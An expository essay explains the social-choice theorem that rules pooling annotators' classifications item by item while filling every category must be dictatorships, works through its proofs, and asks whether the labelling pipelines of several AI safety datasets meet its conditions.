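# Whether the dictatorship theorem for pooled classifications applies to safety-labelled training data

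## What does the dictatorship theorem say, and why might it matter for safety labels?

Classification aggregation is the problem of combining several people's sortings of the same items into one sorting. It belongs to social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' separate opinions into collective decisions, as in elections. The problem arises in machine learning when several annotators label the same training data and disagree. Endriss and Fernández treated this early on as a social choice problem in *Collective Annotation of Linguistic Resources*, with language data from online volunteers in mind. More recently, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) listed labelling among the collective decisions made throughout the development of an AI system, in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*.

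Makers of safety datasets also want examples of every harm category they use, such as violence, self-harm and fraud. Developers use these datasets to train and test guard models, which are classifiers that screen requests to an AI system and its responses, and a classifier can hardly learn to recognise fraud from data in which nothing is labelled as fraud. In *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a dataset of 1.5 million training instances built from images, requests and responses, the request and response examples span all 15 harm categories. To check the labels in *ShieldCLIP* (2026), three annotators decided by majority vote whether each sample's text and image were safe, and the samples had to cover the whole taxonomy of harmful content. Some datasets also allow only one category per item. For *PL-Guard* (2025), a Polish safety benchmark, three annotators chose the single hazard category that fitted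 best.

Some categories are small to begin with. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) reports that the GuardZoo collection has 10,647 samples that each fall under only one kind of harm, and that 70 of these concern child abuse. A random batch of 150 such samples would contain about one concerning child abuse.

A team may want to pool its annotators' labels by voting on each item and still have at least one item in every category. A 2016 theorem shows that no such voting method can guarantee this unless one annotator's labels decide the result for every item.

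### Three annotators, four items

In an invented example, three annotators sort four items into violence (V), self-harm (S) and fraud (F). Item 1 might be a demand for money backed by a threat, which one annotator labels fraud and another labels violence.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | F | V | S | V |
| Annotator 2 | V | F | S | V |
| Annotator 3 | V | V | F | S |
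| Majority | V | V | S | V |

Each annotator has used all three categories. Majority voting decides every item by two votes to one, giving V on items 1, 2 and 4 and S on item 3, so the pooled list contains no fraud.

Of the twelve labels in the table, six are V, three are S and three are F. Fraud therefore has as many labels as self-harm, so lack of support does not explain this. But two of the S labels fall on the same item, while the F labels fall on three different items and lose on each. All three annotators think that the set contains exactly one case of fraud, but they disagree about which item it is.

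To protect the fraud category, a team might use a more cautious rule that labels an item F if any annotator does and otherwise follows the majority. On the same lists, this rule gives F, F, F, V, which leaves three items in fraud and none in self-harm.

### The conditions

In the table above, the number of items *m* is 4, the number of categories *n* is 3 and the number of annotators *p* is 3. *Classification aggregation* (Filmus, 2026) lays the problem out in the same kind of table, with a row for each annotator and a column for each item. A **per-item rule** chooses the pooled label for each item using only the labels the annotators gave that item, a property the literature calls independence. Formally, each item *i* has a function *f<sub>i</sub>* that takes the *p* labels in its column and returns one label, and different items may have different functions.

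Majority voting and the cautious rule about fraud are both per-item rules. For item 1, majority voting takes the input F, V, V and returns V. It doesn't use the other three columns, so fraud's losses on items 2 and 3 don't affect the result for item 1.

**Unanimity** means that if all annotators give an item the same label, the pooled label is that label: *f<sub>i</sub>*(*j*, …, *j*) = *j* for every item *i* and category *j*. The annotators in the table never all agree on an item, so unanimity doesn't restrict the pooled labels there. If all three had labelled item 1 as fraud, majority voting would have returned F, as unanimity requires.

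**Surjectivity** means that every category contains at least one item. The theorem requires this of each annotator's list and of the pooled list. In the example, the three annotators' lists are surjective, but the majority's is not. Without the requirement on annotators, all three could put all four items under violence. Unanimity would then force the pooled list to be V, V, V, V, and no rule, not even a dictatorship, could fill the other two categories.

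A rule is a **dictatorship** if the pooled label for every item is the one a particular annotator gave, however the others label the items. In symbols, there is an annotator *k* such that *f<sub>i</sub>*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>p</sub>*) = *x<sub>k</sub>* for every item *i*. If annotator 1 is the dictator, the pooled list in the example is F, V, S, V.

It has to be the same annotator throughout. Suppose that annotator 3 decides item 1 and annotator 1 decides the rest, perhaps because each knows the subject better. The pooled list is then V, V, S, V, and fraud is empty again. (Some versions of the theorem also count a rule as a dictatorship if it copies one annotator after a fixed renaming of the categories, turning every V into an F and every F into a V, for instance. Unanimity excludes such renamings.)

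### The theorem

*A theorem on aggregating classifications* (Maniquet and Mongin, 2016) proves that if there are at least three categories and at least as many items as categories (*m* ≥ *n* ≥ 3), every per-item rule that satisfies unanimity and surjectivity is a dictatorship. The result holds for any number of annotators. Requiring at least as many items as categories excludes no workable case, since three items, for example, cannot fill four categories. *Classification aggregation without unanimity* (Cailloux, Hervouin and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to two categories with three or more items and weakens the unanimity condition.

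Surjectivity requires the pooled list to fill every category for every combination of lists that the annotators could hand in, however unlikely. In the four-item example, an annotator who uses all three categories must use one of them twice. There are 3 ways to choose that category, 6 ways to choose the two items that receive it, and 2 ways to assign the other two categories, which makes 36 possible lists. Three annotators can therefore produce 36³ = 46,656 combinations. By the theorem, any per-item rule that respects unanimity and has no dictator leaves a category empty on at least one of these combinations. The theorem does not establish how many more there are, or whether real annotators would ever produce one.

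Conversely, every dictatorship meets the conditions. Suppose annotator 1 decides every label. The pooled label for an item then depends only on annotator 1's label for that item, so this is a per-item rule. If all annotators agree on an item, the pooled label is the one they agree on, so unanimity holds. Since annotator 1's list uses every category, so does the pooled list. *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* (Fioravanti, Kurata and Stamatis, 2026) therefore states that the per-item rules that meet the conditions are exactly the dictatorships.

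Dropping any one of the three conditions allows other rules. Majority voting works item by item and respects unanimity but violates surjectivity. A fixed-label rule, which ignores the annotators and always returns V, S, F, V, works item by item and fills every category, but it violates unanimity because it returns V for item 1 even when all three annotators choose fraud.

A vote on whole lists, an example from Cailloux and colleagues, gives up the per-item condition. The list that the most annotators handed in wins, and a fixed order of preference breaks ties. Since the winner is always some annotator's own list, it fills every category and contains any label on which everyone agrees. But an item's pooled label can change even when no annotator changes their label for that item. In the table, each of the three lists has one supporter. Suppose the tie goes to annotator 1's list, so item 1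 becomes F. If annotator 2 then switches to annotator 3's list, that list wins with two supporters and item 1 becomes V, although annotator 2 labelled item 1 V both before and after the switch.

### Where the theorem comes from

The case of two categories is older. In *On the Question "Who Is a J?"* (1997), Kasher and Rubinstein asked how a society should settle who belongs to a group when every member has a view about every member. For example, a state that naturalises Jews under a special law needs to settle who is a Jew before it can apply the law. Kasher and Rubinstein used a theorem from earlier work by Rubinstein and Peter Fishburn: if everyone accepts that there is at least one J and at least one non-J, only a dictatorship satisfies the per-item condition and unanimity. *A Proof for 'Who is a J' Impossibility Theorem* (Saporiti, 2011) restates the theorem for more than two participants,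 using the example of countries judging which of them are democracies.

Kasher and Rubinstein also show that majority voting can classify everyone as a J even when each voter names one non-J. Suppose that, of three people, the first counts persons 1 and 2 as Js, the second counts 1 and 3, and the third counts 2 and 3. Each person gets two votes out of three, so all three are classified as Js. Fraud disappears from the four-item table in the same way.

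Maniquet and Mongin wanted a result that covered more than two categories and applied to institutions. In an earlier working paper, *Judgment Aggregation Theory Can Entail New Social Choice Results*, they mention draft boards, which must send some conscripts to each branch of the armed forces, and committees that must give every referee a share of the research proposals. A charity has to decide which members will be chairperson, secretary and treasurer, and cannot leave an office vacant. Fioravanti and colleagues add a town that sets aside a separate budget for each theme of public project, and so cannot spend its biodiversity money if no proposal is classified under biodiversity.

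Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem is about combining voters' rankings of at least three candidates into one collective ranking. If the method must always produce a ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and order any two candidates based only on how the voters order those two, then the result is always the same voter's ranking. Maniquet and Mongin's theorem has the same structure, but people sort items instead of ranking candidates, and the collective sorting of each item must depend only on how they sort that item.

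### What a labelling team would have to give up

A labelling team may use three annotators so that two can correct a slip by the third. It may also want more than one view in the data, because people differ about what counts as harm. A dictatorship defeats both purposes, because the other two annotators' labels never affect the dataset and the dictator's slips go straight into it.

The theorem is not an argument for appointing a dictator. Kasher and Rubinstein call their analysis a purely logical exercise and remark that Arrow's theorem does not support dictatorship either. They recommend using such theorems to find out which condition one does not really accept. Maniquet and Mongin thought that in their examples the categories, and the need to fill them, often come with the institution, which leaves a "thorny choice" between unanimity and the per-item condition. A safety team may be better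 placed than a draft board if it can accept an occasional empty category, though Filmus has proved a version of the theorem that allows for rare failures, under assumptions about how the labels arise. Does a team that pools safety labels item by item and needs every category filled have to accept a dictator?

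## Why does the ban on empty categories force a dictator?

A per-item rule decides each item separately, so it cannot put an item in a category just because that category would otherwise be empty. To avoid empty categories, its functions *f*<sub>1</sub>, …, *f<sub>m</sub>* must be chosen in advance so that every category gets at least one item, whatever lists the annotators hand in. Cailloux and colleagues prove, under one mild further assumption, that with more items than categories these functions must all copy the same annotator, possibly after a fixed renaming of the categories.

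The further assumption is **citizen sovereignty**, which means that for every item and every category, some column of labels leads the rule to put that item in that category. Unanimity implies this, because the pooled label is fraud whenever every annotator labels the item fraud. But citizen sovereignty is much weaker, because the column that produces fraud can be any column, even one in which no annotator chose fraud.

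The proof works for any number of annotators and all *m* > *n* ≥ 2, but an example with four items and three categories, violence (V), self-harm (S) and fraud (F), is enough to show every step. A list is complete if it uses all three categories. Every annotator's list and the pooled list must be complete.

### Agreed labels come out as a renaming of the categories

Suppose all annotators label item 1 V, item 2 S and item 3 F. Their lists are then complete however they label item 4. By citizen sovereignty, some column of labels for item 4 makes its pooled label V.

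| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every annotator | V | S | F | a column that yields V |
| Pooled | ? | ? | ? | V |

Surjectivity requires S and F to appear in the pooled list, so they must be among the labels of the first three items. If we replace item 4's column with one that yields S, the first three pooled labels stay the same, because the rule works item by item, but surjectivity now requires them to include V and F. The first three labels therefore contain each of the three categories exactly once. If we write π(V), π(S) and π(F) for the pooled labels of items 1, 2 and 3, then π is a renaming of the categories.

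The argument so far covers V on item 1, S on item 2 and F on item 3. To see what happens when everyone labels item 4 as V, we can give item 1 a column that yields something other than π(V), such as π(S).

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every annotator | a column that yields π(S) | S | F | V |
| Pooled | π(S) | π(S) | π(F) | ? |

Items 2, 3 and 4 ensure that every annotator uses every category. Only item 4 can still receive the pooled label π(V), and it must, because no pooled category may be empty. Similar tables, with the items in other roles, show that the same renaming applies to every category on every item.

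Applying the inverse of π to every pooled label produces a rule that respects unanimity. The new rule still works item by item and still fills every category, since renaming categories cannot empty any of them. The rest of the proof can therefore assume that when all annotators give an item the same label, the rule assigns that label.

### Two items with swapped labels get one label each

Next, suppose that every annotator labels one of items 1 and 2 V and the other S, though not all the same way round. Everyone labels items 3 and 4 F. With three annotators, the lists might be these:

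| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | V | S | F | F |
| Annotator 2 | S | V | F | F |
| Annotator 3 | S | V | F | F |
| Pooled | ? | ? | F | F |

All three lists are complete. The agreed labels make items 3 and 4 F, so surjectivity requires one of items 1 and 2 to get V and the other S. Which item gets V depends on the rule, but *f*<sub>1</sub>(V, S, S) and *f*<sub>2</sub>(S, V, V) are always different. They remain different when these two columns occur in another set of lists, because each function depends only on the labels for its own item. The same argument works for any two items and any two categories, and the rest of the proof relies on this swap property.

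With only two categories, V and S, there is no F to put on the remaining items, so the argument needs a small change. If everyone labels all the remaining items V, surjectivity requires an S on item 1 or item 2. If everyone labels them S, it requires a V there. The pooled labels of items 1 and 2 are the same in both cases, so they must be one V and one S. (The 2023 preprint by Cailloux and colleagues instead gives all the remaining items the same column as item 2, which shows only that some item differs from item 1. Using agreed labels closes this gap.)

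### Switching annotators one at a time

If all annotators label item 3 V, its pooled label is V. Suppose they then change their labels for item 3 to S one at a time, in order, starting with annotator 1. Once they have all switched, the pooled label is S. The pivotal annotator, *k*, is the one whose switch first makes the pooled label S.

Just before *k* switches, the annotators before *k* label item 3 S, while *k* and everyone after *k* label it V, and its pooled label is still V. Suppose item 2 has the swapped column, with V from the annotators before *k* and S from *k* and everyone after. By the swap property, item 2's pooled label is S.

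Now combine that column for item 2 with item 3's column just after *k*'s switch:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators before *k* | anything | V | S | F |
| Annotator *k* | V | S | S | F |
| Annotators after *k* | anything | S | V | F |
| Pooled | ? | S | S | F |

Every list here is complete. The annotators before and after *k* use both V and S on items 2 and 3, and *k* has a V on item 1. In the pooled list, items 2 and 3 are both S and item 4 is F. That leaves only item 1 to be V, as surjectivity requires. This holds whatever labels the other annotators gave item 1, so annotator *k* alone can make it V.

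Majority voting with three annotators has no such annotator, so the table ought to produce an empty category, and it does. (Cailloux and colleagues do not work through this case.) The pivotal annotator is annotator 2, since item 3 changes from V to S at the second of the three switches. If the other two annotators label item 1 S, the lists are as follows:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
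| Annotator 1 | S | V | S | F |
| Annotator 2 | V | S | S | F |
| Annotator 3 | S | S | V | F |
| Majority | S | S | S | F |

Violence disappears here in the same way as fraud did in the earlier four-item example.

This step uses three items for V and S and one for each of the other *n* − 2 categories. It needs at least *n* + 1 items, so the proof does not cover equal numbers of items and categories.

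### One annotator decides every category and every item

Repeating the argument for other items and categories shows that, for each item and category, some annotator can impose that category on that item. For any single item, the same annotator must be able to impose every category. If annotator 1 could impose V on item 1 and annotator 2 could impose S, a column with V from annotator 1 and S from annotator 2 would have to produce both labels. This step does not use surjectivity. The pooled label for each item is therefore always the label that one particular annotator gave it.

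Different items might still have different deciders. Suppose that annotator 1 decides item 1 and annotator 2 decides item 2, and consider these lists:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | V | S | F | F |
| Everyone else | S | V | F | F |
| Pooled | V | V | F | F |

The self-harm category is empty, which violates surjectivity. The same annotator must therefore decide both items, and the same argument for other pairs shows that this annotator decides every item. Restoring the renaming from the first step gives *f<sub>i</sub>*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>p</sub>*) = π(*x<sub>k</sub>*) for every item *i*.

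Cailloux and colleagues took the method of following a pivotal voter from N. N. Yu's 2012 proof of Arrow's theorem. In their 2016 proof, Maniquet and Mongin consider groups of annotators who can together decide a label, and show that such groups can be reduced to a single person.

An earlier argument used judgment aggregation, the study of groups that answer several linked questions. Dokow and Holzman determined which restrictions on combinations of yes/no answers force a dictator (*Aggregation of binary evaluations*, 2010), and worked towards the same result for questions with more than two answers (*Aggregation of Non-binary Evaluations*, 2008). In their working paper, Maniquet and Mongin treated each item as a question and each category as an answer, and showed that the ban on empty categories meets Dokow and Holzman's conditions if *m* > *n* ≥ 3 or *m* = *n* ≥ 4.

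### What unanimity contributes

If the proof had assumed unanimity from the start, the first step would have been unnecessary, because agreed labels would come out unchanged and π would leave every category as it is. No later step uses unanimity for anything else. Cailloux and colleagues therefore give it a minor role and describe the theorem as essentially "a tension between independence and the surjectivity of classifications", where "independence" is their term for the per-item condition. In a later paper, *Anonymous and neutral classification aggregation*, Cailloux, Hervouin and colleagues compare this result with a theorem that Robert Wilson published in 1972. Wilson replaced unanimity with citizen sovereignty in Arrow's setting and still obtained an impossibility.

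If a team tries to escape the theorem by giving up unanimity but keeps citizen sovereignty, it gains only dictatorships with a renaming as new rules, and nobody would want those for safety labels. To gain any other rule, it would have to give up citizen sovereignty as well.

### Every rule that never leaves a category empty

Filmus drops all conditions on how the pooled labels must relate to the annotators' labels, and asks which per-item rules always fill every category. For *m* ≥ *n* ≥ 2, except when both are 2, there are two kinds:

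- dictatorships, with or without a renaming: some annotator *k* and some renaming π give *f<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) = π(*x<sub>k</sub>*) for every item *i*;
- **fixed-label rules**: for every category *j*, there is at least one item *i* with *f<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) = *j*, whatever the labels *x* in its column.

Filmus calls a fixed-label rule a certificate, because the fixed items certify that no category is empty. Both kinds of rule clearly fill every category, but it is difficult to show that no other rule does.

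A fixed-label rule can still give the annotators some influence. In the four-item example, a team could fix item 1 as V, item 2 as S and item 3 as F, and decide item 4 by majority vote. With 10,000 items and 15 categories, it could fix 15 items and vote on the other 9,985. But the annotators have no say on the fixed items, so the rule violates citizen sovereignty as well as unanimity. An item so clear that annotators almost always agree on it can have much the same effect as a fixed item. When there are as many items as categories, the team has to fix every item, and the annotators have no influence.

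The result also excludes mixtures of fixed labels and copying. Suppose that item 4 is always F, while items 1, 2 and 3 copy annotator 1. If annotator 1's list is F, F, V, S, the pooled list is F, F, V, F, and self-harm is empty because the fixed label on item 4 replaced annotator 1's only S.

Filmus's list implies the theorem of Cailloux and colleagues, because citizen sovereignty excludes every fixed-label rule on the list and leaves only the dictatorships. The list also covers the case where the number of items equals the number of categories, as long as there are at least three of each. Their proof does not cover that case.

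### Reducing the problem to one annotator

The proof of the list relies on a general result in Filmus's *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* (2025), whose main theorems Filmus has also formalised in the proof checker Lean. Holding the last annotator's list constant turns a rule for *p* annotators into a rule for *p* − 1, so by induction it is enough to understand rules for two annotators. With three or more categories, a further argument reduces two annotators to one, provided that certain unusual two-annotator rules do not exist. With two categories and at least three items, the 2025 paper gives the list directly.

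One unusual rule would give both annotators equal power. Under this rule, V = 0, S = 1 and F = 2, and the pooled label is the sum of the two annotators' numbers, with 3 counting as 0 and 4 as 1. The pooled label changes whenever one annotator changes a label and the other doesn't, so neither is a dictator. But if annotator 1's list is V, S, F, V and annotator 2's is V, F, S, V, every sum is 0 or 3, so the pooled list is V, V, V, V, which leaves S and F empty.

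Filmus's 2026 paper gives an argument that no rule of this kind can work. If we fix annotator 1's list, we get a rule for annotator 2 alone, and in the case at issue it must rename annotator 2's labels in the same way on every item. If annotator 1's list then changes from V, S, F, V to V, F, S, V, the label for item 1 is still V, so the renaming on item 1 stays the same. Since all items share one renaming, it also stays the same on item 2, where annotator 1's label has changed from S to F. That change therefore doesn't affect the pooled label, which contradicts the assumption that any change by either annotator does.

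### The matrix proof

The case of one annotator is not trivial. A rule could rename the categories on one item but not on another, or merge two of them. If there are as many items as categories, Filmus settles the matter with a square table that has one row for each item and one column for each label the annotator could give it. Each cell contains the resulting pooled label. Here is an invented rule that exchanges V and S on item 1 only:

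| | Annotator says V | Annotator says S | Annotator says F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | S | V | F |
| Item 2 | V | S | F |
| Item 3 | V | S | F |

With three items and three categories, a complete list uses each category once, so it selects one cell from each row and one from each column. The selected cells must contain V, S and F once each, or a category is empty. In the table above, the list S, V, F selects V, V and F, which leaves S empty, so this rule fails.

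The proof has three steps:

1. The lists V, S, F; S, F, V; and F, V, S between them select every cell exactly once. Each selection must contain each category once, so each category fills exactly three of the nine cells.
2. Two cells with the same category must share a row or a column. If they did not, some complete list would select both, as in the table above, and surjectivity would fail. Three cells can share rows or columns in every pair only if all three lie in one row or all three lie in one column. Each category therefore fills a whole row or a whole column.
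3. A full row and a full column would cross in a cell that had to contain two categories. So either every category fills a row, or every category fills a column.

The surviving tables have one of these two forms, shown side by side with the annotator's possible labels at the top:

| | V | S | F | | V | S | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | V | V | V | | S | F | V |
| Item 2 | S | S | S | | S | F | V |
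| Item 3 | F | F | F | | S | F | V |

On the left, each row is constant, so the annotator's labels make no difference and the rule is a fixed-label rule. On the right, each column is constant, so the rule renames the annotator's labels in the same way for every item and is a dictatorship. The same argument works for *n* items and *n* categories, using *n* lists that together cover the table.

Falik and Friedgut (2012), in *Between Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite; A representation theoretic approach*, had already proved the case of equal numbers for rankings, with any number of annotators. In their version, voters rank candidates, and each candidate's final position may depend only on the positions the voters gave that candidate. The positions correspond to categories, and each holds exactly one candidate. Their proof uses the algebra of permutations and is much longer than the matrix argument.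 Filmus reports using ChatGPT to help prove the lemma for one annotator, and checking the proof.

When there are more items than categories, an annotator can use a label several times, and the proof becomes a counting argument. With four items and three categories, the table has twelve cells. Suppose no item is fixed as fraud. If there were three different items, one for each of the labels V, S and F, on which that label does not turn into F, the annotator could give them those labels and give the fourth item any label that does not turn into F on it. Fraud would then be empty. Since the rule never leaves fraud empty, three such items cannot exist.

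Hall's marriage theorem, a standard result about matching, implies that some group of *x* labels has at most *x* − 1 suitable items. All *x* labels turn into F on each of the other items. There are at least 5 − *x* of these, so fraud fills at least *x*(5 − *x*) cells. The group cannot contain all three labels, because an item on which all three turned into F would be fixed as fraud. Fraud therefore fills at least four cells if *x* = 1 and at least six if *x* = 2.

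The same holds for every category without a fixed item, which gives three cases:

- If no category has a fixed item, each needs at least four of the twelve cells, so each gets exactly four. Then *x* = 1 for all of them, which means that a single label turns into that category on all four items. The rule applies one renaming throughout.
- If only violence has a fixed item, self-harm and fraud must share the other three rows, which have nine cells. A value of *x* = 1 would require all four rows, so both categories need *x* = 2 and six cells each. Twelve cells do not fit into nine.
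- If violence and self-harm have fixed items, at most two rows remain for fraud. It needs at least three, so this is impossible too.

The only other possibility is that all three categories have fixed items, which makes the rule a fixed-label rule. Filmus does the corresponding count for all sizes with *m* > *n* ≥ 3.

### Two items and two categories

With only two items and two categories, majority voting by an odd number of annotators never leaves a category empty. Each annotator must use both categories, so they label one item V and the other S. The labels for item 2 are therefore those for item 1 with V and S exchanged, so the two items get opposite majority labels.

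| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | V | S |
| Annotator 2 | V | S |
| Annotator 3 | S | V |
| Majority | V | S |

Every annotator who votes V on item 1 votes S on item 2, so if V wins on item 1, S wins on item 2 by the same margin. An odd number of annotators cannot tie. With an even number, a tie on one item means a tie on the other. Resolving both ties as V would leave S empty, but resolving item 1 as V and item 2 as S would fill both categories.

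More generally, Filmus shows that a per-item rule works in this case exactly when *f*<sub>2</sub> mirrors *f*<sub>1</sub>, meaning that *f*<sub>2</sub> gives the same result as exchanging V and S in item 2's column, applying *f*<sub>1</sub>, and exchanging V and S in the output. The function *f*<sub>1</sub> can be anything. Cailloux and colleagues had given the same description for rules that respect unanimity. With three annotators there are eight possible columns, and unanimity determines the result for two of them. The other six leave 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 choices of *f*<sub>1</sub>, of which only three are dictatorships.

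With a third item, an annotator's label for item 1 no longer determines their label for item 2. Majority voting can then leave a category empty, as in Kasher and Rubinstein's example, where it classifies all three people as Js.

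## Do safety-data pipelines have the form the theorem describes?

The theorem assumes that all annotators label the same fixed batch, give each item one category and use every category at least once. The rule for combining their labels must decide each item from that item's labels alone, and must put at least one item in every category whatever labels the annotators submit. Real labelling projects depart from these conditions in several ways. Some departures make it even harder to guarantee that every category is filled, because even copying a single annotator, the theorem's "dictator", no longer works. Others let a team fill every category by ordinary voting.

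### How four datasets get their labels

*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure that most resembles the voting examples above. Twelve annotators at NVIDIA labelled 29,048 prompts and conversations for the Aegis 2.0 dataset. They produced 86,736 annotations, about three per example, without seeing each other's work. The list of harms has 12 core categories, such as violence, threats and sexual content involving minors. If none of these fitted, annotators could choose "Other" and describe the harm in their own words. The team later sorted these descriptions into nine finer categories, including fraud and malware. Annotators could assign several categories to an example but were told to choose as few as possible.

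The majority label is unsafe for 15,012 examples, safe for 10,196 and borderline ("need caution") for 3,840. Each unsafe example also has a primary harm category, which is the one the most annotators chose, with ties broken at random. Ghosh and colleagues use this plurality rule to chart the dataset's contents, but the labels on which they train their guard model can list several categories for one example. The chart omits categories with fewer than 150 examples, and the team was collecting more data on threats and on sexual content involving minors.

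GuardZoo takes its 32,460 conversations from nine older datasets, with the most coming from Aegis 2.0. According to *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, three commercial language models first labelled each conversation as safe or unsafe and named which of 15 harm categories applied. All three gave exactly the same answer for 20,133 conversations, and that answer became the label. Human annotators, from a team with a stable core of 20 to 30 people, decided the final label for the other 12,327. Of the 16,423 unsafe conversations, 5,776 fall under more than one category.

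*SafeAtlas-VL* uses one procedure for images and another for text. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o each judged the safety of an image and chose a harm category. The team discarded images on which the two models disagreed, then sampled from the rest by safety level and harm category. The training set has 228,727 of these images. It also has 1,274,557 requests and responses, which got their categories without a vote. The team compared 238 million candidate images with written descriptions of harmful scenes and gave each selected image the category of the description it matched best. Requests and responses written for that image inherited its category. Three guard models then judged how unsafe each request or response was, and if all three found it safe, its category became "none".

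*PL-Guard* started with labels that Meta's guard model Llama Guard had proposed for 7,387 Polish questions and answers. Three annotators independently reviewed the first 100 items. They agreed closely, so only one of them reviewed each remaining item. Llama Guard had proposed a single hazard for 99% of the items, so the annotators chose one label per item, either "safe" or one of 14 hazards.

| Dataset | Items | Harm categories | Annotators per item | Pooling rule | Ties and disputes | Smallest category |
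|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 29,048 | 12 core, 9 finer | about 3 people | most-chosen category | random draw | under 150 examples |
| GuardZoo | 32,460 | 15 | 3 models | full agreement | human decision | child abuse, 70 |
| *SafeAtlas-VL*, images | 228,727 | 15 | 2 models | full agreement | image discarded | defamation, 259 |
| *SafeAtlas-VL*, text | 1,274,557 | 15 | 3 models, for safety only | category of the matching description | none | defamation, 4,755 |
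| *PL-Guard* | 7,387 | 14 | 3 people for 100 items, then 1 | reviewer's choice | not reported | 50 in the test set |

The figure for child abuse counts only conversations with a single harm category. All four datasets also have a label for safe items, which would count as one more category in the theorem.

None of the four projects meets all six of the theorem's conditions:

| Condition | Aegis 2.0 | GuardZoo | *SafeAtlas-VL*, images | *PL-Guard* |
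|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling works item by item | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Each item has one category | primary category only | no | yes | yes |
| Each annotator must use every category | no | no | no | no |
| Each annotator labels every item | no | only the models | yes | first 100 items only |
| The batch is fixed in advance | partly | yes | no | not for the test set |
| The rule must work for all possible answers | no | no | no | no |

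### Pooling item by item

The per-item condition fits all four datasets. Maniquet and Mongin's theorem concerns rules that involve no chance, but a short original argument applies it to the random tie-break in Aegis 2.0. Suppose three annotators each choose one category per item. Before labelling begins, the team draws a random order of the categories for each item, which it will use to break any tie on that item. Every outcome has the same probability as it would if the team made the draw afterwards. Once it has drawn the orders, the team has an ordinary per-item rule that respects unanimity. The rule is not a dictatorship, because any two annotators who agree outvote the third. The theorem therefore implies that, for any orders drawn, some combination of the annotators' lists leaves a category empty, although the draw affects which combinations do so.

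The GuardZoo procedure is a per-item rule too, if we count the human reviewer as a fourth annotator who has an opinion on every item but gives it only when the models disagree. The rule respects unanimity and has no dictator, since the reviewer cannot overrule three models that agree, and no model can overrule the reviewer when they disagree. So it can fail as well. Here is an invented case, again with violence (V), self-harm (S) and fraud (F), and one category per item:

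| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | V | S | F | S |
| Model B | V | F | S | F |
| Model C | V | S | F | F |
| Reviewer's opinion | F | V | S | V |
| Pooled | V | V | S | V |

All four lists use every category, but the pooled list labels no item as fraud. The reviewer would label only item 1 as fraud, but never sees it because the models agree that it is violence. Fraud is among the models' labels for the other three items, but the reviewer decides against it.

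*PL-Guard* and *SafeAtlas-VL* meet the condition of one category per item, but GuardZoo does not. In Aegis 2.0, annotators can name several categories, but each item has only one primary category. The plurality rule can still fail there, because annotators may name just one category each, so every combination of lists on which the rule fails remains possible. If the pooled labels can also contain several categories, as in GuardZoo, one item can fill several categories, and the theorem no longer applies directly.

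### Annotators who leave categories empty

None of the four projects required each annotator to use every category. Such a requirement would force an annotator whose items include no fraud to mislabel one of them as fraud.

Without the requirement, the only per-item rules that always fill every category are fixed-label rules. The proof is original and takes only a few lines:

1. Suppose the annotators may hand in any lists at all, and the rule has no fixed item for fraud, meaning no item that it labels as fraud whatever the annotators say.
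2. For each item, there is then at least one column of labels for which the rule returns something other than fraud.
3. Give every item such a column at the same time. The annotators may hand in the resulting lists, since they may hand in any lists, and the pooled list contains no fraud.
4. The same argument works for every other category. A rule that never leaves a category empty must therefore have a fixed item for each one, which makes it a fixed-label rule.

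The third step makes this proof much easier than the proofs of the original theorem. In those proofs, the columns also had to leave every annotator with a complete list, so they could not be chosen separately for each item.

A dictatorship fails here because the dictator can label everything as violence. The other annotators' lists don't affect the result, so a team relying on a dictator would need to impose the requirement on that annotator alone.

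Some safety datasets get all their category labels from a single annotator. *GLiGuard* (2026) uses the WildGuardTrain dataset, which had safe and unsafe labels for its prompts and responses but no labels for the kind of harm, so GPT-4.1 assigned one of 14 harm categories to each unsafe sample. With one annotator there is nothing to pool, so GPT-4.1 is trivially a dictator. But if it assigned no samples to one of the 14 categories, that category would be empty.

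*HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark made from the written reasoning of AI models, combines the two approaches. Eight people in two groups of four labelled some of the sentences, discussed their disagreements and settled the labels by majority vote. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled the full dataset, with sentences from the human set as examples in its instructions. The model was used to make large-scale labelling possible, not to prevent empty categories. A person's label for one sentence could change the model's label for another through these examples, so the process as a whole does not meet the per-item condition if we count the people as annotators.

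### Annotators who label only some of the items

A dictator has to label every item, and in many projects nobody does. If the twelve annotators of Aegis 2.0 shared the work equally, each labelled about 7,228 examples, a quarter of the total. The three annotators of *PL-Guard* had only the first 100 items in common. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), six university students labelled prompts that were hard for an ensemble of filters to classify. All six labelled the same 30 prompts as a trial, and then each labelled a separate share of about 320.

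With no possible dictator, is there another per-item rule that always fills every category? If the annotators may leave categories empty, the proof above already shows that only fixed-label rules do. But suppose we make a more favourable assumption, that every annotator would use every category if they labelled the whole batch. The answer is still the same, by another short original proof:

1. Imagine that each annotator has a complete list for the whole batch, but the rule ignores their labels for items outside their share. This is still a per-item rule.
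2. If it fills every category for all such lists, it must be one of the two kinds that Filmus found, a dictatorship (possibly with a renaming) or a fixed-label rule. This holds for all batches except those with two items and two categories.
3. In a dictatorship, the pooled label for every item changes whenever the dictator's label for that item does. But every annotator has at least one item outside their share, where the rule ignores their label. So nobody can be the dictator.
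4. Only fixed-label rules remain.

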